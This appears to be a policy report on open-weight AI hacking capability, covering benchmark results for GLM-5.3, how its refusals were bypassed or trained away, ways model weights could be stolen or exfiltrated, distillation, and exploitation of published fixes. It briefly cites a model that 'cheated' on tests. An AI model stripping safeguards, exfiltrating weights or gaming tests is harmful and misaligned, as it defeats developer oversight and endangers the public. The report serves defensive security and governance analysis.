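On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, Z.ai would test the model and strengthen its controls while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. KrASIA reported that Z.ai would at first limit the most sensitive functions to these partners and verified users, an arrangement called *trusted access*. Z.ai then published the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company had already acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the weights.

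Z.ai called GLM-5.3's hacking ability "emergent" in the title of its announcement, but Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise. This lends some support to Beren's view that developers can pursue hacking skill on purpose. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and credited every gain to later training.

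GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, and two months later Z.ai had built a model from the same base that was much better at attacks. Another organisation with enough hardware and expertise could have tried something similar with the published weights. Few have Z.ai's resources, but the number who could try grows as training methods spread and computing gets cheaper. A developer that judges a model safe to publish is therefore also guessing what capabilities others will be able to add later.

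The two-week delay probably achieved little by itself. In the exposure rule, it moved *A* back by 14 days, but many organisations take months to install fixes. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. These are the company's own figures, and the count can fall a lot once people check the raw findings. Noze points out that in the research behind CyberGym, one of the benchmarks on which Z.ai reported scores, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed nine zero-days.

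Defenders had a better warning from the closed models, because Anthropic had shown in April, four months before Z.ai's announcement, how well a model could write exploits. Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights also told everyone when such a model would be available to download. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

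### What testers found

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports Anthropic's tests of the model. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic and CAISI both used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets the flawed program and the fix, and must turn the flaw into the most powerful exploit it can.

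*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's runs, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In a second test, on other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. The gap in either test could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had no successes in the second test.

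Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws with eight hours of work by the model and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. Trained researchers chose the targets and guided this work, so it does not show what a beginner could do.

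Anthropic's most quoted finding is that attackers could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* warns that this range combines results from different conditions. Two methods that did not change the weights succeeded 64% and 92% of the time. The 100% came from a copy that Anthropic had altered to weaken its refusals. The alteration cost about $4,400 in computing and lowered the model's performance on some hacking tests by only a few per cent.

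A single organisation with modest funds can remove a published model's refusals and share the altered copy with people who couldn't have made it. Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison fairly describes what attackers face, but nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's weights, so the hardest condition, in which the weights are altered, has no equivalent for Claude. The official version of GLM-5.3 refused ordinary harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

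Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic was considering a stock market listing when it published the tests. A finding that a cheaper, freely available rival model is dangerous helps Anthropic's business, so results from testers without that interest are stronger evidence.

Japan's AI Safety Institute supplied such results on 30 October. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) that GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 of 16 points on ExploitBench, against 3.37 for GLM-5.2. It reached the highest level in 8 of 41 tasks, and in 7 of those (17% of all tasks) its exploit could run any code the attacker chose. In Anthropic's tests, it built a complete exploit in a somewhat smaller share of attempts, 12%, so Anthropic does not seem to have exaggerated, at least about exploit writing.

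The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion, because GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 in its first test, well below GLM-5.2. The score was low because the model never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings for the model's record of its own reasoning, in the software that passes tasks and results to the model, and the score rose almost fourteenfold. It could not tell which change had mattered most. It retested only the two GLM models with the new settings, so its finding that GLM-5.3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 5.22, is less certain.

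On 2 October, the same institute had reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It had tested GLM-5.2, but Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3 in August. Careful testing takes weeks, which is a large part of a lag of a few months. Officials who rely on the latest published assessment may therefore be relying on results for a model that attackers have already replaced.

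GLM-5.3 did worse on longer attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests.

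| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits for known browser flaws | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Full control of other open-source programs | 4 of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2: none |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Average exploit score, out of 16 | 8.34 | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.22; GLM-5.2: 3.37 |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios | Leading closed models, in separate tests: 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 |

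Anthropic's claim that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in open-weight form is therefore right about writing exploits for known flaws but doubtful about whole attacks. Barry's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag between open-weight and closed models also casts doubt on the claim, because counting back from August puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

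Irregular also found evidence that GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws partly reflects memorization. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to locate them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. This helps it spot a planted change but is much less useful for finding a flaw that was already in the original. Closed models do the same, so the problem affects comparisons less than claims about zero-days. The Japanese institute similarly cautions that GLM-5.3 may have seen published analyses of the flaws ExploitBench uses during training. It adds that the test leaves out the browser's other protections, as Anthropic's Firefox test did.

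### Safeguards meant to survive publication

Ordinary refusal training mostly teaches a model not to use knowledge it still has, so a little retraining can undo the refusals. Researchers have tried two ways of building more durable safeguards into the weights.

One safeguard for open-weight models is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out texts related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models kept their other abilities and withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example in a document or through a search tool.

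Filtering training data suits knowledge that appears in a fairly small number of specialised texts. It looks much less promising for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A developer could remove articles about exploits but could hardly remove code and still sell a programming model. GLM-5.3 also improved through practice, and filtering texts would not have prevented that.

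The other approach is to train the model to resist tampering. The developer repeatedly simulates attempts to retrain the model for harm and adjusts the weights so that such attempts fail. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained this way withstood thousands of steps of harmful retraining. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that small changes to the retraining procedure could defeat them. An attacker with a copy of the weights can keep trying new attacks for years without anyone noticing, including attacks the developer didn't think to simulate.

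A developer that can't rely on any safeguard can still test how dangerous its model would be without them. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible at hacking and at biological tasks that could help someone make a weapon. The retrained versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. OpenAI took this as support for publishing.

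This test assumes that someone will remove the model's refusals, so it is a better basis for an irreversible decision than a test of whether the model refuses. But its result depends on how skilled the developer is at making its own model dangerous, and the Japanese institute's first score for GLM-5.3 shows how badly a competent tester can underestimate a model. The result also holds only for the training methods available at the time, and Z.ai's gains from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 took two months.

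### Criminal use so far

Criminals use open-weight models. The security company CrowdStrike has reported that criminals used a DeepSeek model against victims in 14 countries. The Japanese institute cites reports that attackers installed open-weight models on hijacked cloud systems, which gave them expensive hardware at someone else's expense. Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which, according to researchers at the company Dream, the attackers used open-source AI agents. This case is less clear because an agent is the software around a model, and open-source agent software can also use a closed model.

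None of these cases measures *uplift*, meaning how much better the attackers did than they would have done with their existing tools. Criminals attacked victims in many countries long before they had AI, and a gang might use a model only to save time on work it could do anyway. To show uplift, an investigator would need to compare similar attackers with and without the model, or find an attack in which the model did something its users clearly could not. If the attacker used a DeepSeek model through a hosted service, even proven uplift would not show that publishing the weights was to blame.

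In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects the effect to be large. He argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that private AI could change it deeply by helping with many tasks at once, including attacks in which one person supervises a team of AI agents. This is a forecast of what such models make possible, which the known cases neither confirm nor refute.

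The small number of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Developers don't see what happens on a private copy of a model, so investigators learn of misuse only if attackers leave traces on a victim's machines or lose control of their own. Even then, investigators may not be able to tell which model the attackers used.

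## How model weights could be stolen, and what a thief would gain

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, and a closed model's safeguards keep most customers from using all of its offensive ability. A thief who copies the weights of one of the best closed models gets the more capable model and can use it without those safeguards.

### Routes to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to gain access to a developer's weights, drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets, though not necessarily AI developers. Most of the 38 fall into four classes.

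An outside intruder can exploit a software flaw, steal a password, bypass the login system, or find a less protected copy of the weights. The attack may begin on a computer far removed from the one that holds the weights. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, whose breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, even though a patch had been available for more than two years.

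Insiders already have some of the access that an intruder would have to gain. An attacker can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. RAND's experts disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

Attackers can get round a developer's defences by breaking into its suppliers. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, gives the example of the F-35 fighter aircraft project, in which Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies and used that access to reach others. An AI developer similarly depends on data centres, chip makers, contractors and a lot of third-party software.

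Attackers with physical access can tamper with a machine or pick up signals it gives off as it runs. RAND's list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover.

An attacker needs only one of these routes to work, so strong protection on one does not make up for weak protection on another. Suppose an attacker can try nine kinds of attack, and each has an independent 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). If the developer blocks one kind completely, the chance falls only to 34%. Real attacks are not independent or equally likely to work, but the example shows why RAND advises developers to defend against the whole range of attacks.

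### Five tiers of attacker, five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five tiers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and defines a security level for each tier. A developer at security level 3 (SL3), for example, can probably stop attackers in the third tier and below. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same tiers.

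| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
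| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and state powers such as intercepting communications |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The most capable states can each run more than 100 fourth-tier operations a year, but only a handful of fifth-tier ones. The level of security a developer needs therefore depends partly on how highly a foreign agency prioritizes it as a target, and training a more useful model can be enough to raise that priority.

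SL1 and SL2 mostly require good ordinary practice, such as prompt software updates and guarded data centres. At SL3, the developer has to assume that the attacker works at the company or has already got in, so RAND calls for two independent layers of security, rising to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, the developer also keeps any weights that are not serving customers on a network with no outside connection. In 2024, RAND thought no developer could yet reach this level.

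RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. RAND suspects its estimates of attackers' abilities are too low, because the most advanced attacks often stay secret.

AI may also have made RAND's 2024 scale out of date, because the scale measures attackers by their staff and budgets. In AISI's test on a simulated research company, a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, which even RAND's amateur could afford. Nobody was defending that network, and a model is less help with bribing an engineer or getting past a guard. But if models supply skills that used to require a team, a developer that doesn't improve its security will drop to a lower level on the scale. It can avoid this only by using the same models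 to find its weaknesses before attackers do.

### Where developers stand

In February 2024, Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. The unverified Financial Times report of December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If both are right, these companies moved only slightly up the scale in nearly three years. Even that may have required large improvements, since their attackers were improving too.

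In 2025 Anthropic began applying its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. The critical post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the full list of attackers the standard covers, which includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The list leaves out "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" and state attackers who devise new methods for a particular target.

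This roughly matches RAND's third level. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service could therefore defeat Anthropic's protections even if Anthropic met its own standard. Outsiders also can't easily tell how well the standard works for staff at partner companies who can physically reach the machines but aren't authorized to read the weights.

Anthropic has since raised its aims. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the 2026 version of the company's safety policy requires protection against insiders, recommends that the whole industry extend that protection to cover even chief executives, and names RAND's SL4. But a recommendation to the industry is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* acknowledges that some safeguards are difficult for one company to achieve alone.

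Models' growing skill at hacking has also affected how Anthropic thinks about protecting its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that the safety policy sets formal thresholds for four threats and that offensive hacking is not one of them. But concern about hacking did more than anything else to change the company's report, including its appendix on weight security.

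Independent comparisons of developers are scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for summer 2026 graded nine companies, and none scored above a C+. But eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* does not include weight security in its list of the index's six subject areas. A government deciding how much to worry about theft must therefore rely mostly on what the companies choose to disclose, or on its own intelligence agencies.

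### What the main protections stop

The simplest protection is to let fewer people and machines reach the weights. Most employees need to use a model rather than copy it, so a developer can give them software that only sends questions to the model and returns its answers. An intruder who takes over such an employee's account then gets only the same access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights themselves. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

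Two-person approval means nobody can reach the weights without a colleague's consent. It stops a lone insider, or a hacker with one stolen account, unless they can trick the second person or bypass the approval system.

An invented example shows how much these two measures can reduce the risk. Suppose 200 people have access, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of working for a thief. The chance that at least one does is about 18%. If the developer cuts the number with access to 20, the chance falls to 2%. If it keeps all 200 but requires two people to agree, the thief needs at least two accomplices, and the chance of having them is also about 2%. The calculation's weakest assumption is independence, since an agency that has recruited one employee may use that person to recruit another.

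*Confidential computing* protects weights while the model is running. Developers can encrypt stored weights fairly easily, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them, and normally anyone who controls the machine can then read them. With confidential computing, the hardware decrypts them only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. This helps against an intruder who has taken over the machine or a dishonest worker at a cloud company, but it doesn't help if the chip or the software inside the protected area has a flaw. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as a major improvement, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use.

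### Slowing the thief down

Weights are very large files, so a developer can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. Anthropic has introduced a preliminary version of this protection.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief could copy it in about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take about 9 days.

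| Speed of outgoing data | Full model (1 terabyte) | Compressed to half the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |

The cap gives the developer time to notice the theft but does not stop it. If monitoring has an independent 20% chance each day of catching the transfer, a thief who needs 9.3 days has a 13% chance of finishing unnoticed. At 1 gigabit per second, that chance would be 98%.

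Thieves can make the cap less effective by compressing the weights, usually by storing each number less precisely. This may make the model slightly worse, but in this example, halving the file's size raises the thief's chance from 13% to 36%.

They can also send the data at a tenth of the permitted speed, which is less conspicuous but takes ten times as long. If the daily chance of detection also falls to a tenth, from 20% to 2%, the thief's chance of success rises only from 13% to 15%. If the daily chance of detection falls to 1%, the chance of success rises to 39%. Slowing down therefore helps much only if it cuts the daily chance of detection by a larger factor than it cuts the speed. The delay also shortens the thief's lead. If open-weight developers match the model within four to seven months of its release, a thief who starts on the release date and takes three months will be ahead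 for only one to four months.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, others ineffective and a serious obstacle to normal work. Both views can be right, depending on where the developer puts the cap. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out about 4 terabytes of text, at roughly four bytes per token. A cap on the whole service must allow that much, so a thief who could use the full allowance would have the example model in six hours. But if 1,000 servers share the work equally and each has its own cap, a thief who controls one server would need 250 days.

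An intruder might also switch off a cap on network traffic if only software enforces it, so RAND's SL4 requires hardware enforcement. Such a cap would not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive.

### What security costs

These protections slow research. A researcher who wants to retrain a model or study how it works inside needs more than the ability to send it prompts, and each request for deeper access takes up a colleague's time. At SL4, RAND expects much larger losses of productivity and convenience than at lower levels. At SL5, engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault in a running service. The measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration most were the most controversial among RAND's experts.

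Ladish guessed, without much confidence, that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent this much would fall behind competitors that did not. Most of the damage from a theft could fall on the public, so even a company that guards its own interests well may spend too little on security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied how seven American schemes, in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, get companies to adopt common security standards. They expect self-regulation to produce uneven security in AI. Government-enforced standards would probably achieve the most, but would also burden the industry most.

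Some of the cost may be avoidable if only a few sites need the highest protection. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes isolated centres for running models, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. RAND believes developers could build them with proven technology. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry would make the centres unsuitable for most customers, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not protect copies of the same weights in ordinary data centres.

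### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In the first, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted them online in March 2023. In the second, a model from the French developer Mistral leaked in January 2024 through a customer with early access.

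In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to people outside the company, so nobody had to break into its systems. The leaks therefore don't contradict Bengio and colleagues, who knew of no confirmed theft. They provide little evidence of how well developers' defences would withstand a serious attack, but they show that when a developer shares weights with partners, the security of those weights depends on the least careful partner.

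Prosecutors have mostly dealt with secrets other than model weights. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Center for AI Safety reports that in autumn 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging a company meeting room.

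A thief could learn how to train a better model by bugging a meeting room, but couldn't steal a terabyte of weights that way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think such ideas are harder to protect than weights, because many people know them and can give them away in a short conversation. They estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor with plenty of hardware might therefore prefer the methods, which would also help with its next model, while someone who only wants to attack a hospital would prefer the weights.

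The short list of known thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If each theft of weights had an independent 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 73% chance that three thefts all stayed secret, and a 35% chance that ten did. The list is better evidence that public leaks are rare, because everyone can see those.

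### Copying a model through its answers

Some of what politicians and companies call the theft of AI models is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. CyberInsider notes that developers also use the technique legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that collect answers from a competitor's model on a huge scale and against the competitor's wishes.

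To do this, a company opens many accounts, sends large numbers of questions, and trains its model to answer as the better model did. Ten billion tokens of answers would take up about 40 gigabytes, 4% of the size of the example model above. A cap on outgoing data can't prevent this, because the answers are what the developer sells.

RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods of attack. Unlike a thief who takes the weights, a company that distills a model gets only part of its ability and still needs a model of its own and the hardware to train it. The original developer can also look for suspicious patterns in the questions, close accounts and filter the answers. If the service refuses to write exploits, the company gets few exploits to train on. But hacking skill seems to rise with programming skill, so training on harmless programming answers might still make the new model better at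 attacks.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had disguised their locations to collect answers from ChatGPT. Google described campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts intended to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini models. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports both claims alongside Anthropic's. Companies that complain of distillation have a commercial interest in restricting competitors. However, Toner (2026), who left OpenAI's board in 2023, also told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies.

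On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing six companies of distillation attacks on US AI models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said these companies had together obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

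The agencies also called distillation a central part of how these companies develop models. That is harder to establish than whether the companies collected answers, because a company can gather billions of tokens and still make most of its progress through its own research. Z.ai, for example, credited the gains in GLM-5.3 to further training of its own earlier model.

But distillation could shorten the adaptation buffer. DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of their models, so anything they learn from a closed model can soon be available to everyone. A closed developer could therefore lose part of its lead even if no one steals its weights.

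### What different thieves could do with the weights

To run a stolen model, a thief needs enough hardware and the model's *architecture*, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The example model would fit in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, but a thief might use two eight-chip servers to leave room for the model's working data. An organised group could rent these servers, though it would need many more to run hundreds of copies at once. The group would also have to build its own scaffold to let the model carry out long attacks, and it would not get the developer's later improvements.

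A state intelligence agency has the best chance of stealing well-guarded weights and the most reason to keep the theft secret. It may have its own hardware and experienced hackers who can tell which of the model's findings are worth using. It could spend the months before other countries catch up looking for zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers) in the systems it cares about. Any it finds will stay useful after the model is out of date, until someone else finds and fixes them. A state whose AI developers are nearly as good as the ones it stole from gains little beyond these vulnerabilities, while a state with weak developers gains more but may not have the chips to use the model widely.

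Open-weight models reduce what a criminal group would gain from stealing a closed model. GLM-5.3 is free to download and nearly matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits for known flaws, while RAND's third-tier operation costs up to $1 million. Theft makes sense for criminals mainly if a closed model can carry out whole attacks that open-weight models can't, or if they plan to sell the weights or extort the developer. They could probably remove a stolen model's refusals cheaply. Ladish reports that his research group did this with Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

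Some criminals could probably steal model weights where defences are poor. Ladish describes how Lapsus$, a loosely organised hacking group, stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees from the chip maker Nvidia in 2022. The group first got in by deceiving people and did not need zero-days.

A rival developer can do the most with the weights, because it has the staff and hardware to keep training the model. Z.ai took two months to turn GLM-5.2 into a much stronger attacker, and a rival could do the same with a stolen model without depending on the original developer for updates. The rival could also study the weights for clues to how the model was built, or distil the model without any limit on questions. Selling the result openly would be harder, since the original developer might recognise its own model. Ladish worries that a company willing to steal a model would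 be less careful with it than its developer.

A leaker needs little more than access to the file and an internet connection, and may be acting out of protest or for attention rather than planning an attack. The result resembles an open-weight release without advance notice. But because the leak is public, defenders can start emergency work that day, which they can't do after a secret theft.

Stolen weights may also pass from one kind of thief to another. A criminal who sells a copy cannot control what the buyer does with it, and a state agency that steals the weights can itself be robbed, as happened to the NSA before others used its stolen hacking tools around the world in 2017. Each new holder is another possible source of leaks, and the developer cannot control how well any of them guard their copies.

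## From a capability to damage: the time between a fix and its installation

The hacking tools stolen from the NSA did their worst damage in 2017 on machines whose owners could already have installed a fix. AI models now let attackers build such tools much faster. The harm from a new capability therefore depends heavily on how long fixes take to reach vulnerable machines, no matter how the capability spreads.

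### The stages of an attack

An attack through a software flaw has roughly five stages, and AI has changed some of them much more than others.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Searches a program, or reads a published fix | Much cheaper |
| Build an exploit | Turns the flaw into working code | Much cheaper since early 2026 |
| Find and reach targets | Looks for machines with the flaw and a way to contact them | Somewhat cheaper; simple scanning was already automatic |
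| Get in and spread | Takes over one machine, then others, without alerting anyone | Cheaper on undefended test networks; unclear where a security team is watching |
| Profit or disrupt | Sells data, demands a ransom or shuts systems down | Least changed |

When Anthropic used Claude to search Firefox for flaws, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the program while people checked and submitted the first report. The team eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and filed 112 reports. Exploits have become cheap too. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 solved a difficult exploit-writing task in just over three hours for about $50. Heelan ran four copies at once, so the true cost was closer to $150. The target, QuickJS, is a real program for running JavaScript, but he warns that it is far smaller and simpler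 than the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox.

The later stages still take time and money. A gang that has locked a company's files has to negotiate, collect the ransom and hide it from the police. Someone who wants to cut off a town's water has to understand the equipment at the plant that supplies it. In an invented example, an attack takes 30 days of exploit writing and 20 days of other work. If a model cuts the exploit writing to one day, the attack takes 21 days instead of 50, and a model that wrote exploits instantly would save only one more day.

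Many intruders also skip the first two stages. Lapsus$ got into Nvidia by deceiving people, and faster fixes would not have stopped it.

### How a fix shows attackers the flaw

Programmers repair a flaw by changing the code around it, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see the change and may be able to work out what was wrong. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on users' machines. Security researchers call a flaw an *N-day* once it is public, because attackers have had some number of days to work on it.

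In open-source software, the gap has two parts. Mozilla puts fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships the version that contains them. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, so an attacker first has to notice which changes matter for security. During this first part, even careful users can't install the fix. The second part starts when the update ships and lasts until each user installs it. Windows normally has only the second part, because outsiders first see a fix when Microsoft ships it.

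An attacker looking for a zero-day may have to search a whole program, but exploiting an N-day mainly requires reading the versions before and after the fix and the maker's notes. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that Google gives this as the reason attackers find AI more useful for N-days. Reading this material used to be slow work for a small number of specialists. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days.

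Defenders who use AI to find flaws also create more fixes for attackers to read. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Repairing them makes the software safer, but each visible fix also opens a patch gap.

### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues reported in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* how well Anthropic's models could turn fixes into exploits. They began with 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Each model received a fix and two builds of the engine, one with the flaw and one without. It first had to produce a crash that happened only in the flawed build, which proved it had found the right flaw. Then it had to write an exploit that read a secret file the engine should not be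 able to reach.

Claude Mythos Preview used 14 of the 18 flaws to crash the engine and wrote working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two exploits. Fixes in this set were public for a median of 19 days before Firefox users could get them, and Mozilla releases fixes faster than most software makers.

The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the system's source code, so the models had to work from the finished programs and a partial, automatically generated reconstruction of the code. Mythos Preview used 18 of 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, to cause crashes. It built complete exploits for eight, which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. No other model built a complete exploit. The eight cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

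Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes using 13 of them and wrote a full exploit for one rated unlikely. Many organisations use such ratings, which are made with human attackers in mind, to help decide what to fix first.

These results would not translate directly into attacks on real users. The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine by itself, so the exploits did not have to escape the browser's sandbox, as was also true in Anthropic's earlier test. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that escaping the sandbox usually takes a separate flaw. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Anthropic also told the models which changes were security fixes and switched off its safeguards. However, each model had only three attempts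 per flaw at each step, and an attacker could pay for more.

### Epoch AI's test with an open-weight model

Anthropic's test did not show whether an attacker without access to Mythos Preview could do the same. Epoch AI tested this with GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had published in August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a set-up meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. It told the model to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. The model then chose the flaws itself and worked without help.

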